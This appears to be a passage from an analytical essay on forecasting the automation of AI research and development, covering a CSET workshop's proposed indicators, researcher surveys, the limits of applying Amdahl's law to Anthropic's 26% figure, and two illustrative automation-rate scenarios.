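In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe. Participants broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it. They disagreed about how likely it was, whether AI progress would speed up or level off, and how much better than the best people AI could become. They also disagreed about whether AI that could do AI research would be good at much else. A company might fully automate its research and still lack the data to make its models useful in, say, manufacturing.

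Much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how automation would unfold. Some participants expected each improvement to make the next one easier. Others thought AI could fully automate the research and progress could still "fizzle" rather than explode, because ideas would get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Others expected a fixed set of human tasks to limit the pace, or new human tasks to keep appearing.

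The workshop's proposed indicators fall into three groups:

- **General abilities.** Can AI finish long tasks, handle messy ones and learn new skills on the job?
- **Tests of AI research.** How well does AI do at engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy, and how long does it take to get from each level to the next?
- **Signs inside companies.** What do companies spend on people and on AI, whom do they hire, how large are the tasks they delegate, and how far ahead of the public models are their internal ones?

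Toner and colleagues consider three indicators especially feasible and valuable: the length of tasks that AI can finish, the pace of AI R&D, and researchers' own impressions. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since provided some of this information for one company. A less obvious indicator is whether people keep finding new kinds of work as AI takes over the old kinds. If they do, a fall in the share of today's tasks done by people would be a poor guide to when people stop being necessary.

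Researchers' impressions have a mixed record. In August 2024, Owen asked eight of them what to expect over the next five years (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). Two thought that AI agents would write code and run experiments from ordinary instructions. Two expected only modest help, one of whom called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between. OpenAI announced its automated research intern only two years later, so the most optimistic answers were closest and may still have been too cautious.

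The same eight researchers all correctly expected engineering to be automated first. Most said that forming hypotheses and planning were vital but took relatively little time. If that is typical, AI could eliminate most of the hours people spend on a research project while still leaving them most of the decisions.

### Why the 26% is not a value for Amdahl's law

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D is probably the wrong value for p in Amdahl's law, because it would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times even if Claude did that work instantly. METR estimates that the overall acceleration is already about two times, and Cotra's rough figure for researchers alone is ten.

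The main problem is that p is a share of the time the work took before automation. Suppose a project used to take 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of everything else, and AI cuts the coding to five hours. The correct value of p is 50%, but coding now takes up only five of the 55 hours staff spend on the project, or 9%. Weighting tasks by current staff time can therefore hide the automation that has worked best. Tadepalli describes a catalogue of Anthropic's R&D that weights 378 kinds of task by staff time, but Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't correct for this.

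The 26% also leaves out any time Claude saves on tasks researchers still lead, and it may include work that nobody would otherwise have done. Applying Amdahl's law would require Anthropic to publish how long each kind of task took before AI and how long it takes now, including time spent checking.

### Two scenarios from the same starting point

Even a perfect value of p would describe only the present. Suppose two companies both still need people for 40% of their research, measured by the time it took before AI, and machines do the rest 50 times faster. The only difference is that the human share halves every six months at one company and every three years at the other. These numbers are illustrative.

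| Years from the start | Human share, halving every six months | Speed-up | Human share, halving every three years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 8.5 | 32% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 22 | 25% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 38 | 20% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 49 | 13% | 7.0 |

The fast company automates 99% of its original work in about two years and eight months, while the slow one takes 16 years. Nobody could tell them apart on the first day, even with an accurate measurement of how much each had automated. A forecaster would need at least two measurements, some time apart, and would have to assume that each company will automate its remaining tasks at the same rate as the earlier ones.

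The evidence supports different rates for different tasks. Tadepalli's figures imply that the human share halves about every 100 days, which is faster than at the fast company, but they come from tasks with clear answers. On the *TASTE* test of research proposals, newer models showed no improvement. If most of the remaining 40% is work of that kind, the slow company's rate could be the better estimate, or could even be too optimistic. METR's simpler model, which reaches 99% automation in about 2032, falls between the two companies if both start now.

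Repeated halving also never reaches zero, so to become fully automated, either company would still have to hand its last human task over to machines or find that it could do without the task.

These speed-ups are for labour, and their effect on progress depends on compute. If each company's compute stays fixed, the square-root formula puts the pace of progress after two years at 4.7 times the original for the fast company and 1.9 times for the slow one. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figures are 1.9 and 1.6. In that case the two companies would progress at similar speeds, even though people would do a fortieth of the original work at the fast company and a quarter at the slow one.
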